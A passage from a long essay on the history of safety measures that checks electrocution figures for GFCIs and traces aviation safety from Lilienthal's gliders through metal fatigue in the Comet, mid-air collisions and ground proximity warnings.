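ESFI also lists the number of "GFCI protected homes" for each year, but its first figure, 12,993,400 for 1975, is not credible. McConnaughey's figures imply that builders completed about 8.7 million homes in 1971–75, only about 5.2 million of them after the outdoor rule took effect in 1973. ESFI's number seems to be a running total of all homes built since 1968, the first year in its table, when no rule covered ordinary houses. The bathroom rule could have reached at most about 1.3 million homes by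 the end of 1975, and it applied only in places that had adopted the new edition.

A corrected count shows that deaths fell too fast early on for GFCIs to have been the main cause. Consumer products killed an average of 537 people a year in 1971–75 and 340 in 1985, a fall of 37%. By 1985 builders had completed about 20 million homes since the outdoor rule took effect, equal to about 24% of occupied homes. If GFCIs had prevented every outdoor and bathroom death in these newer homes, the total would have been about 11% lower, assuming deaths were spread evenly over old and new homes. Including garages and GFCIs added to older homes would increase this somewhat, but probably not to 37%.

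Electrocutions that did not involve consumer products provide another check. Many happened at work or involved power lines, where household GFCIs offer no protection. Between the 1970s and the 1990s these deaths fell by 58% per person, while consumer-product deaths fell by 67%. Better resuscitation should have reduced both, so the difference is a rough measure of the effect of changes specific to homes and appliances. If consumer-product deaths had fallen by only 58%, there would have been about 255 a year in the 1990s instead of 202.

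Double insulation, grounded sockets and the 1969 limit on leakage also protected people who used appliances, so not all of the extra 53 lives saved a year are due to GFCIs. But GFCIs on construction sites saved some workers, so the difference between the two groups understates the effect of GFCIs.

An estimate from the number of new homes gives a similar result. At the rates of the early 1970s, outdoor and bathroom shocks killed about 1.8 people a year per million homes. During the 1990s, the country had an average of about 30 million homes built since 1975, so GFCIs in these homes could have prevented about 55 deaths a year. The estimate leaves out kitchens and older homes, which would raise it, and devices that did not work, which would lower it.

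If the risk per person had stayed at its 1970s level, consumer products would have killed about 400 more people a year in the 1990s than they did. By both estimates, GFCIs account for only about an eighth of that improvement. The estimates are crude, but even if the true share were twice as large, most of the improvement would have come from something else, most likely safer appliances. People replace a drill or a hair dryer every few years, so a better design soon reaches old houses that a wiring rule does not affect. National death totals cannot show how much double insulation, grounding and lower leakage each contributed.

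### What if GFCIs did not exist?

ESFI gives a very different answer. It estimates that without GFCI requirements there would be 603% more electrocutions and 1,118% more electrocutions from consumer products. The only input it states is that American homes used 0.7 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1978 and 1.5 trillion in 2020, an increase of 114%. The fullest account, by Independent Electrical Contractors, gives the same input and the results but doesn't show the steps between them.

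Scaling up deaths in proportion to electricity use does not produce these numbers. There were 984 electrocutions in 1978, so an increase of 114% would give about 2,100, roughly 750% more than the 249 in 2020. The method would also be unsound, because running an air conditioner twice as long uses more electricity but doesn't make anyone touch a live wire more often.

The two percentages do not fit together either. Applied to recent yearly averages of 249 electrocutions, 41 of them from consumer products, they imply about 1,750 deaths a year without GFCIs, 500 of them from consumer products. Consumer-product deaths would be about the same as in the 1970s, while all other deaths would have doubled, from 610 to about 1,250. But household GFCIs mainly prevent consumer-product deaths, so removing them should increase those deaths more than the others.

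Deerwester wrote more carefully in 2022 that ESFI had used the electricity figures "to speculate" and that there "could have been up to" that many more deaths. ESFI's page now presents the percentages as what would happen, qualified only by the word "estimated".

Another of ESFI's figures seems to be missing context. ESFI says the CPSC estimates that proper GFCI protection could prevent 47% of current electrocutions. In Karels's memo, 47% is a share of deaths from consumer products, based on accidents in 1999. Applying it to all 249 electrocutions in 2020 would give 117 preventable deaths, almost three times as many as consumer products caused that year.

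ESFI's claim that GFCIs have saved thousands of lives does not depend on these percentages. Applying the rate of 1.8 deaths a year per million homes to every home built after 1975 gives about 2,700 deaths prevented by 2020. This estimate assumes that the devices worked and that the danger would otherwise have stayed the same, so it may be too high for bathrooms and outdoor sockets, but it leaves out lives saved in kitchens, in older houses and at work.

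## Flying from the first gliders to federal regulation, 1896 to 1938

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, flew gliders of his own design more than a thousand times in the 1890s. He hung beneath the wings and steered by swinging his body. On August 9, 1896, rising warm air lifted the glider's nose, the wing stalled about 50 feet above the ground, and he crashed. He died the next day, according to *Aviation cold case*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA.

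A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight angle. Raising the nose increases this angle and the lift until, at about 15 degrees on a typical wing, the air stops following the upper surface and much of the lift disappears. This is called a stall, and a pilot recovers from it by lowering the nose. The Helmholtz Association's *Project Lilienthal* explains that Lilienthal could not steer his glider well enough to do this.

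Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2016) tested a replica of Lilienthal's glider. It flew about as well as the training gliders of the 1920s and 1930s, but it would have become uncontrollable once its nose rose too far. In DW's *120 years ago* (2016), Andreas Dillmann, who led the work, blamed Lilienthal for flying in that weather. But the design was also at fault, because anyone who flew such a glider often enough would eventually misjudge the wind.

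### Control before power

Lilienthal's death prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, to take up flying. They decided to solve the problem of control first and leave the engine until last. They flew their early gliders as kites, so that a crash would damage only the glider. When they went up themselves, they stayed low over the sand at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The published tables of aerodynamic data proved unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings.

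The Wright brothers' main invention for control was wing warping. The pilot pulled cables that twisted the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. That side gained lift and rose, which let him level the aircraft after a gust or bank it into a turn. The rising wing also had more drag, which pulled the nose away from the turn, so the brothers added a movable rudder.

The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903, after four years of experiments in which neither was seriously injured. Samuel Langley, who had more money and an earlier start, concentrated on power, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice that autumn. Some writers now recommend the Wrights' method as a model for developing AI.

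The method left some dangers in place. Dillmann told DLR that NASA had tested the Wrights' powered aircraft in a wind tunnel and found it unstable at every speed. An unstable aircraft does not steady itself after a gust, so the pilot must correct it constantly. The brothers had learned to do this over hundreds of glides, but their later pupils had much less practice.

On September 17, 1908, Orville Wright was demonstrating an aircraft to the US Army when a propeller blade split and the machine dived into the ground. The crash badly injured him and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in a powered airplane. Trials with kites and gliders could not have revealed this fault, because they have no propellers.

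### How many early pilots died

In 1910 the Wrights formed a team of exhibition pilots to advertise their aircraft. Ralph Johnstone died that November when his aircraft went into a steep spiral dive over Denver and did not recover. Arch Hoxsey died in almost the same way on New Year's Eve. According to Centennial of Flight's *The Frank Coffyn Collection*, nobody ever established the cause of Johnstone's crash, though his teammate Walter Brookins thought he had fallen out and others thought the wings had collapsed. The brothers disbanded the team in November 1911. By the end of 1912, five of its roughly ten pilots had died in crashes.

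Newspapers' lists of dead aviators are poor evidence. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Brookins often appeared on them, although he lived to 63. Military figures are also of little use for calculating risk. *Those Daring Young Men*, an article on the exhibition team, says that 11 soldiers had died in airplane crashes by 1913, but not how many soldiers flew. *Quite Young Limbs That Bled*, a thesis on American aviation in the First World War, describes the Army Air Service as the only arm of the US military that lost more men to violent deaths outside combat than in combat.

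The best early record of pilot deaths is for airmail. The US Post Office took over mail flights from the Army in August 1918 and hired civilian pilots. USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928* reports that 34 of about 200 pilots died in crashes by September 1927, or 17%. A Smithsonian Magazine article gives 32 of about 230, or 14%.

Some popular accounts greatly overstate deaths among early airmail pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008) says that 12 of the first 40 pilots had died by the end of 1920, but the hiring dates in USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* show that only 4 of the first 40 died in the service. Smithsonian Magazine's claim that six pilots died in the first week is also wrong, since the first death in Air Mail Pioneers' dated list, *Fatalities in the Line of Duty*, was in December 1918.

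Yet 17% understates the danger of the job, because many pilots left within weeks. One, Lloyd Fanning, started and left on the same day. Deaths per mile are a better measure. According to USPS's *Sky high*, one pilot died for every 97,493 miles flown in 1919, and one for every 1.3 million miles several years later. For a pilot who flew 500 miles a week, the chance of dying within a year would have fallen from about 1 in 4 to about 1 in 50.

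The pilots won one safeguard themselves. In July 1919, after 15 crashes in two weeks, East Coast pilots refused to fly in fog, and the Post Office agreed that officials in Washington would no longer decide when it was safe to fly. HistoryNet says that this made a significant difference, and that 20 of the service's 35 pilot deaths came before 1920. But the dated list has only 5 before 1920 and 9 in 1920. The routes were growing quickly, so the concession may still have saved lives, but the death count does not show it.

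### Stalls, engines and fog

The Air Mail Pioneers' list gives a cause for nearly every death. Of the 34 pilots, 9 died in fog, snow or other poor visibility, 8 after a stall, spin or nose-dive, 4 after fires in the air and 3 after engine failures. Two pilots are counted in two of these groups. The other 12 hit obstacles such as a factory chimney or a river cable, or died in other ways.

Stalls were most dangerous in turns. A banked wing pushes partly sideways, so it must produce more lift to hold the aircraft up, and it therefore stalls at a higher speed:

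stalling speed in a turn = stalling speed in level flight ÷ √(cosine of the bank angle)

An aircraft that stalls at 50 miles an hour in level flight stalls at 59 in a 45-degree bank and at 71 in a 60-degree bank. In September 1923, Harwell Thompson made a safe forced landing, took off again, turned to avoid some cattle and crashed when one wing dropped.

If one wing stalls before the other, the aircraft can begin to spin. The pilot's instinct is to pull the nose up, but this keeps the wings stalled. To recover, he has to push the nose down and turn the rudder against the spin, which takes more height than he has just after takeoff.

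Engines failed far more often than the three deaths suggest. One veteran put the chance of an engine failure on any flight at "fifty-fifty". The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported 6,500 forced landings in the service's first five years, from weather and mechanical trouble. Most pilots survived them, probably because their aircraft landed slowly enough to use a farmer's field. In fog a pilot could not see a field to land in, so some of the deaths listed under fog may have begun with a failing engine.

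### Flying without seeing

The first mail planes had no radios or navigation instruments. Even an excellent pilot could not stay level for long inside a cloud. The fluid in the inner ear responds when a turn begins, but it settles in a steady turn, which then feels like level flight. A pilot who levels the wings feels that he is tilting the other way and may bank back into the turn. If he pulls back on the controls as the aircraft spirals down, he tightens the spiral further.

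Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* describes a test in which a bird that could not see where it was going held its wings high and let itself fall. Pilots in the same position had to learn to ignore their senses and trust gyroscopes. A gyroscope's spinning wheel is mounted to move freely, so its axis keeps pointing the same way while the aircraft tilts around it, and this can show the pilot which way is level. Lawrence Sperry had used gyroscopes to steady an airplane near Paris in June 1914, when he flew low past a crowd with his hands off the controls.

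It took another 15 years to turn this into a way of landing blind. In the late 1920s the philanthropist Daniel Guggenheim's aviation fund set up the Full Flight Laboratory, where an Army pilot, James Doolittle, ran the tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind* says the researchers tried dispersing fog, laying an electrified cable and dragging weights behind the aircraft, without success. A combination of instruments worked:

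| Instrument | What it told the pilot |
|---|---|
| Artificial horizon | Whether the wings and nose were level |
| Directional gyroscope | Which way the aircraft was heading |
| Sensitive altimeter | Height, from air pressure |
| Radio range | Whether he was in line with the runway |
| Radio marker beacons | How far away the runway was |

The altimeter needed regular correction. Air pressure falls by about an inch of mercury for each thousand feet of altitude, so when the weather changed the pressure by a tenth of an inch, the reading was off by about 100 feet. Someone on the ground radioed the current pressure to the pilot. According to NIST, its successor, the Bureau of Standards developed the radio range and marker beacon. The bureau later studied the GFCI.

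On September 24, 1929, Doolittle took off from Mitchel Field, New York, flew, and landed with a hood over his seat that let him see only his instruments. A check pilot rode with him, according to the FAA, today's federal aviation regulator. The flight showed that a pilot who had practiced blind landing more than a hundred times could do it, but ordinary pilots still needed the equipment and the training.

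In February 1934 President Roosevelt canceled the airlines' mail contracts and gave the work to the Army, whose pilots had little experience of flying at night or by instruments. By March 9 there had been dozens of crashes and ten deaths, according to the Online Archive of California's *Army Air Corp. Air Mail Accidents*. The winter was severe, so poor training doesn't account for all of these deaths.

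### An industry that asked for rules

Aviation companies asked for federal inspection, which steamboat owners had fought. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, the companies feared skies full of unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots. Travelers could not tell a careful airline from a careless one, so any crash could frighten customers away from both. The companies also asked because they wanted the government to pay for lights and radio along their routes.

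President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board that recommended federal licensing and inspection, and he signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify that aircraft and their major parts were airworthy, investigate accidents, and set up and maintain navigation aids (FAA, 2012). Licensing and certification let the government examine pilots and aircraft designs before passengers relied on them. Investigations could reveal faults that other aircraft shared.

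William MacCracken, a lawyer and former Army pilot who had campaigned for the law, was the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch. He offered Orville Wright the first pilot's license, but Wright declined, partly because he no longer flew.

The government began publishing safety statistics in 1927. TIME's *1.66% Safer* used the figures for the first half of 1930 to calculate that a man who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled airlines might expect to die in the 282nd year, compared with the 36th in other civil flying, such as instruction and joyrides. This eightfold gap is little evidence of the act's effect, because the act applied to both groups. Airlines had more experienced pilots, and the other group included students, who make mistakes.

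### The crashes of 1931 and 1935

On March 31, 1931, a wooden-winged Fokker airliner broke up over Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach. Investigators eventually suspected that moisture had weakened the glue inside the wing, where an ordinary inspection could not detect the damage. The Aeronautics Branch temporarily grounded aircraft of that type, and airlines turned to all-metal designs.

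In May 1935 an airliner that could not land at Kansas City because of bad weather ran low on fuel and crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico and four others. The Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, blamed the airline. But the Bureau also provided the radio aids and weather information that pilots relied on, so it was judging an accident for which it might have been at fault. A Senate committee held hearings and severely criticized the Bureau.

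The Bureau took over control of traffic between airports on July 6, 1936. Its rules required instrument ratings for pilots and approved equipment on aircraft, according to Lesley Kennedy at History.com. Safety was not improving at the time, as the airline figures in TIME's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) show. The last column converts them to deaths per 100 million passenger-miles.

| Year | Passenger-miles per passenger death | Deaths per 100 million |
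|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 22 million | 4.5 |
| 1934 | 11 million | 9.1 |
| 1935 | 21 million | 4.8 |
| 1936 | 10 million | 10.0 |
| 1937 | 12 million | 8.3 |
| 1938 | 22 million | 4.5 |
| 1939 | 82 million | 1.2 |

A few crashes account for most of the variation. In the first half of 1936, all 27 passenger deaths occurred in five crashes. Airlines had 42 accidents in those six months, and the Bureau attributed 41% of them to errors by airline employees, according to *Air Accidents*, a newspaper report on the Bureau's analysis.

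The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a Civil Aeronautics Authority to regulate safety, fares and routes. It also created a separate three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents, so that the officials who ran the airways would no longer judge their own part in a crash. The airlines supported the act, largely because control of fares and routes would protect them from price-cutting rivals. Investigations stayed separate only until 1940, when Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules.

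The death rate in 1939 was about a quarter of the rate in 1938, but the comparison depends on very few crashes. Two crashes killed nine passengers that year, and the airlines flew about 733 million passenger-miles. One more crash that killed ten passengers would have doubled the rate to 2.6 per 100 million passenger-miles. That would still have been the lowest rate in the table, but one year with so few crashes is too little evidence to show that the new act was responsible.

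## Airliners, metal fatigue and crowded skies, 1945 to 1973

American air traffic more than doubled in the decade after the Second World War, and new airliners flew much higher than the old ones. The safeguards of the 1930s did little to address the hazards that followed. Two airliners could enter the same airspace with no controller watching. Because the air at high altitude is too thin to breathe, passengers sat in a sealed cabin full of compressed air, which could burst like a steam boiler.

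The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet, the first jet airliner, in September 1946. To carry enough passengers far enough at jet speed, it had to be very light and cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners. At that height, the pressure inside the cabin exceeded the pressure outside by up to 8.25 psi, a difference about 50% greater than in other pressurized aircraft. The Comet began carrying passengers on May 2, 1952.

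### The cabin that passed its test

Metal that easily survives a load once may crack after thousands of repetitions, which engineers call fatigue. According to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the first paper on fatigue appeared in 1837, but engineers still had no good way to analyze or test a design for it. Each flight loaded and unloaded the Comet's cabin once.

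British and international rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure and tested a 26-foot front section at twice that working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue. In July 1953 de Havilland began to check that belief by pressurizing the same section about 16,000 more times. Counting some earlier tests, the section went through 18,000 cycles before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

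On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee of the airline, the manufacturer and the Board looked for possible causes and considered fire the most likely. The 18,000 test cycles had persuaded de Havilland's designers that fatigue in the cabin was not a possible cause. The Comet returned to service on March 23 with changes meant to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", as the Board's chairman put it. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew permission for any Comet to fly.

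Researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put the whole cabin of a third Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. They used water, as the boiler inspectors of 1852 had, because a cabin that burst while full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. This Comet had made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more, from a crack that started at the corner of a window.

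The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the figures for all four cabins.

| Cabin | Loaded to twice working pressure? | Pressurizations before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | 18,000 |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | No | 3,060 |
| Comet lost near Elba | No | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | No | 900 |

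The Board's chief technical officer doubted that fatigue explained the losses. If a typical life was about 3,000 flights, he thought it unlikely that two other Comets would both fail at around 1,000. The Farnborough researchers answered that fatigue lives vary by a factor of at least nine among supposedly identical structures under high stress. The lives of the three complete aircraft differed by a factor of only 3.4. The tank test had also left out engine vibration and other strains of real flight.

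Recovered wreckage established the cause of the Elba crash. An Italian fishing boat trawled up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside one of them. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still attached. Most of the Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the explanation for that crash rests mainly on its similarity to the Elba crash.

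### Why the test misled its makers

Tension in the fuselage skin has to pass around each window opening, and it concentrates at the corners. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi there, less than half of the roughly 65,000 psi at which the alloy breaks, but this was an average over two or three inches. From measurements on the tank-tested Comet, the Farnborough researchers estimated about 43,000 psi at the very edge.

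If stress had risen in proportion to pressure, doubling the working pressure would have produced 86,000 psi at the edge, and the metal should have broken. Instead, it stretched permanently at that spot, and the metal around it took more of the load. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size and compressed the stretched part. Each later pressurization had to undo this compression before it could put the corner under tension. If the compression was 20,000 psi, a figure invented for illustration, the stress at working pressure would have been 23,000 psi instead of 43,000.

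The strength test had therefore given the section a protection against fatigue that no Comet in service had. The court said this at least partly explained why the section had lasted 18,000 cycles. The section also had fewer windows than a real cabin, and the stiff wall closing its open end may have changed the stress around the windows.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that an overload might lengthen the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles was an ample margin. The court considered this reasonable given what engineers knew then. Still, the company misled itself by applying more pressure than the rules required. If it had stopped at one and a third times the working pressure, as the rules allowed, the section would probably have cracked much sooner in the fatigue test.

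The court recommended testing two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue, and measuring the stress in both at many points. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through a strength test, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Designers also moved away from the Comet's approach, which relied on giving each critical part a safe life, after which the airline would repair or replace it. Boeing and others designed their jets so that if one part cracked, neighboring parts would carry its load and stop the crack from spreading.

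This hazard was recognized only about two years after the first passenger flight, compared with 20 years for steamboat boilers. The rule followed about two years after that. But the first grounding had not prevented the second crash, because the committee relied on test results that applied to a different question.

### The flight recorder

The Comet investigators had to work out what had happened from bodies and metal on the seabed. In 1954 David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, proposed that aircraft record flight data and voices in a container that could survive a crash. Some military test aircraft already recorded flight data, but none recorded voices, according to the National Museum of Australia. Warren's prototype used a dictation machine that recorded on steel wire. TAHS's *David Warren* (2022), an Australian account of his work, says that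 the prototype held four hours of cockpit speech and took readings from eight instruments every two seconds.

Australia's civil aviation department saw little immediate use for Warren's flight recorder. The air force expected "more expletives than explanations", and the pilots' union said no plane would take off "with Big Brother listening", according to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*. The pilots' worry was reasonable because employers could use a recording to blame or discipline them. The machine reduced this risk somewhat by recording over old speech and keeping only the last few hours.

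A good safety record also reduced interest in the device. Warren told the NZ Herald that his boss compared his efforts to selling ice cream to Eskimos, because Australia had not had a crash in a decade, and advised him to try abroad. He sent his report to the British, American and French authorities but received no reply.

In 1958 Sir Robert Hardingham of the Air Registration Board, which had approved the Comet, saw the recorder on a visit to Melbourne, and manufacturers overseas began to develop it. After a crash in Queensland in 1960, an inquiry recommended recorders for all Australian airliners. In 1967, 13 years after Warren's proposal, Australia became the first country to require both data and voice recorders, according to eMelbourne, an online encyclopedia of the city. After a crash, a recorder can help protect other aircraft by shortening the recognition delay. A recorder on the Comets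 could not have revealed a fatigue crack, but it might have shown that the flights were normal until the cabin burst, which would have weakened the case for fire.

### Two airliners over the Grand Canyon

On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reconstructs what followed. TWA's flight plan was for 19,000 feet and United's was for 21,000. At 9:21 the TWA crew asked for 21,000 feet, and controllers refused because the two courses crossed. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. Controllers agreed and told them about the United flight, because under visual flight rules pilots had to see and avoid other aircraft themselves. The clouds were high enough that this put TWA at 21,000 feet, United's planned altitude.

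By about 10:13 a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both crews, who gave the same altitude and expected to reach the same line across the desert at 10:31. He did not warn them, and the rules did not require him to, because both aircraft had left the controlled airways for more direct routes. They collided over the Grand Canyon at about 10:31, killing all 128 people aboard.

Investigators could not determine why the pilots did not see each other in time. Clouds may have hidden the aircraft, or the crews may have been maneuvering to show passengers the view. Pilots also have trouble noticing another aircraft when both are flying steadily toward the same point, because each seems to stay in one place in the other's window and no movement catches the eye.

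Pilots had failed to avoid each other in good visibility many times before. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Midair Collisions in Civil Aircraft 1938-1960*, compiled in January 1961, lists 32 collisions involving airliners, 27 of them in generally good weather. Most flying took place in clear air, and controllers separated many of the aircraft in cloud, so these figures do not show that clear air was more dangerous than cloud.

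The Civil Aeronautics Board's list only partly supports the FAA's statement that collisions were increasing before 1956 and that none of the 80 between 1950 and 1955 involved two large airliners. Collisions fell from 49 in 1947 to 7 in 1950 before rising to 21 in 1955, and the great majority involved only private and other small aircraft. Two pairs of airliners also collided in the early 1950s. In 1951, two DC-4s collided during training near Oakland, killing three people. In August 1953, two smaller airliners, a United Convair and an American Airlines Convair, collided over Michigan City, Indiana, and nobody died.

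Officials also had plenty of written warnings. A committee formed in 1947 had recommended a modern system of radio navigation, and Congress had accepted its plan. But the Civil Aeronautics Administration, a weak agency inside the Commerce Department, lost part of its budget in the early 1950s. Civil and military officials disagreed about which navigation equipment to adopt, so airlines put off buying any. Radar covered only the areas around large airports. In 1955 a government-commissioned report found that the need for better traffic control had become critical, and President Eisenhower appointed an adviser to plan a new system. The adviser was still working on the plan when the two airliners collided.

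The collision made delay politically damaging. Within two months the civil and military sides agreed on a shared navigation system. In August 1957 Eisenhower signed the Airways Modernization Act, and funding for airways equipment grew. In the spring of 1958, military jets hit two more airliners, over Nevada and Maryland, and 61 people died. The Federal Aviation Act of that year moved responsibility for air safety and the airways from the Commerce Department to a new Federal Aviation Agency, whose head reported directly to the President. The Civil Aeronautics Board continued to investigate accidents.

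The new agency extended positive control, under which controllers keep aircraft apart whatever the weather. Engineers already knew how to build this safeguard. Nearly all the early delay was in funding and requiring it, and installing it took years more. In December 1960 a United DC-8 and a TWA Constellation collided over New York, killing 134 people, although controllers had given instructions to at least one of the planes. Four American collisions on the FAA's list killed about 240 people in all between 1967 and 1971. Airliners later carried equipment that warned their pilots of a collision.

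### What jets did for safety

Airlines bought jets mainly for speed, but jet engines also vibrate less than piston engines and have fewer parts that can wear out. A piston engine burns fuel in separate bursts, which push heavy parts back and forth thousands of times a minute, while a jet burns fuel continuously and turns a shaft in one direction. De Havilland's chief engine engineer told the Comet inquiry that he had no record of a turbine blade failing in that type of engine. BOAC's Comets had by then flown almost 25,000 hours with four engines each, or nearly 100,000 engine-hours. The engineer was describing his own company's product, and an engine can stop for other reasons, but the engines of 1920s mail planes were less reliable.

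More reliable engines help more than one might expect on an aircraft with several of them. If each of four engines has a small chance *p* of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, then

chance that two fail ≈ 6 × *p*²

Suppose each engine on a four-engine airliner has a chance *p* of failing on a flight, and take an invented value of 1 in 1,000. Two engines would then fail on about 6 flights in a million. If *p* fell to 1 in 10,000, two would fail on about 6 flights in 100 million, so making each engine ten times more reliable would make double failures a hundred times rarer. The real gain would be smaller because bad fuel can stop all four engines at once.

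The first jet airliner, the Comet, had better engines but was not safe. The inquiry estimated that the Comets had flown about 10 million miles when the government grounded them. Even if every flight had carried 37 passengers, the number on a Comet that broke up in a storm near Calcutta in 1953, the total would be 370 million passenger-miles. The three crashes killed 80 passengers, or at least 22 for every 100 million passenger-miles. American airlines had lost 10 in 1936, their worst year in that decade's figures. The Comet's rate is still almost 12 without the Calcutta crash, which an Indian court blamed on the storm. The rate is very uncertain because there were so few crashes, but an engine bought for performance had clearly brought a new hazard.

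The main changes of the period had different motives:

| Change | Main reason | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Speed | Fewer parts to fail |
| Cruising above 35,000 feet | Range and payload at jet speed | Less bad weather, but more strain on the cabin |
| Radar and shared navigation | Safety and room for more traffic | Fewer collisions |
| Fatigue tests on unused cabins | Safety | Weak designs found on the ground |
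| Flight recorders | Safety | Faster explanation of crashes |

It is hard to say how much each of them reduced deaths. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, give the chance of a fatal crash in the United States or Canada in 1959 as 1 in 25,000 per departure, compared with 1 in 29 million recently in the United States or Europe. They credit regulation with the improvement. But they do not separate its effect from that of jet engines, which spread through the airlines in the years after the act of 1958. (People debating AI also use the turbojet as an example.)

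The figure for 1959 also looks too high for airline travel as a whole. In 1938 American airlines flew 22 million passenger-miles for each passenger killed, which is a risk of 1 in 25,000 on a flight of 880 miles. Most flights in 1959 were much shorter than that, so a risk of 1 in 25,000 per flight would mean flying had become more dangerous since 1938. The figure may describe only the few jets then in service, which crews and mechanics were still learning to use.

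## Learning from near misses in aviation, 1974 to 2008

Radar helped controllers keep airliners apart, but it also led pilots to rely on controllers for a safe altitude. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington. It was 44 miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

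The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traced the descent to a misunderstanding. The captain believed a controller with radar would not clear him for the approach unless he could descend freely. The controller thought the crew were navigating for themselves and would follow the altitudes on their chart. The chart's side view covered only the last few miles and showed a minimum of 1,800 feet, while its map view showed higher minimums farther out. The captain noticed one of 3,400 feet on the way down but decided the clearance still allowed 1,800. About half an hour earlier, another airline pilot with a similar clearance had asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

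### The warning that did not reach TWA

Six weeks before the crash, a crew from another airline, which NASA (2017) identifies as United, had made the same mistake at Dulles. They flew at 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed without incident and then realized their error when they reviewed the approach. They reported it to their airline, which had started a program that January promising pilots anonymity and no punishment.

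The airline contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles. After that contact, the airline's representative believed that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 miles out and usually watch the flight on radar. The airline then warned its own pilots in a notice. The warning had reached the FAA's local office, but nobody had a way to pass it on to TWA.

TWA had warned the FAA in July 1970 that the ambiguous wording of such clearances could lead to disaster. The FAA cautioned controllers in a notice that December but canceled it six months later. The Air Force had also raised the problem. Yet FAA officials testified after the crash that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The hazard had been on record for at least four years, and the remedy, stating an altitude with each clearance, required no new technology.

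### A warning of rising ground

In a crash like this, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain, a crew in full control of a sound aircraft fly it into the ground without realizing the danger. According to the FAA (1998), studies in the early 1970s had found that a warning device could prevent many such crashes. By the end of 1974 the FAA had required such a device, the ground proximity warning system, on large turbine-powered airliners. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organization, the FAA ordered this device and a new system for reporting incidents before the NTSB published its findings on Flight 514.

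The warning system uses a radio altimeter, which sends radio waves downward and times the echo. An ordinary altimeter shows height above sea level, but a radio altimeter shows height above the ground directly below. A computer measures how fast that height is shrinking. In simplified form, it calculates

time to impact = height above the ground ÷ rate at which the height is shrinking

An aircraft 1,500 feet above the ground and losing 100 feet of that height each second has 15 seconds before impact. An alarm sounds and a recorded voice calls "pull up".

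An alarm that relies on a radio altimeter works when the ground rises gradually but gives little warning of a cliff. At 230 knots, about the speed of Flight 514, an aircraft covers a mile in under 14 seconds. If that mile is flat and ends in a steep ridge, the altimeter shows nothing unusual until the aircraft is almost there. The alarm may also go off when an aircraft is passing safely over a hill.

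False alarms were so common at first that they weakened the safeguard. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20*, a 1981 letter to the FAA, cited a Boeing paper that put unwanted warnings at up to one in ten approaches. Some training maneuvers also set off the alarm. Pilots learned to check their instruments before reacting. They normally respond to a critical warning within 1 to 4 seconds, but flight recorders showed them taking 5 to 15 seconds or longer to respond to this one.

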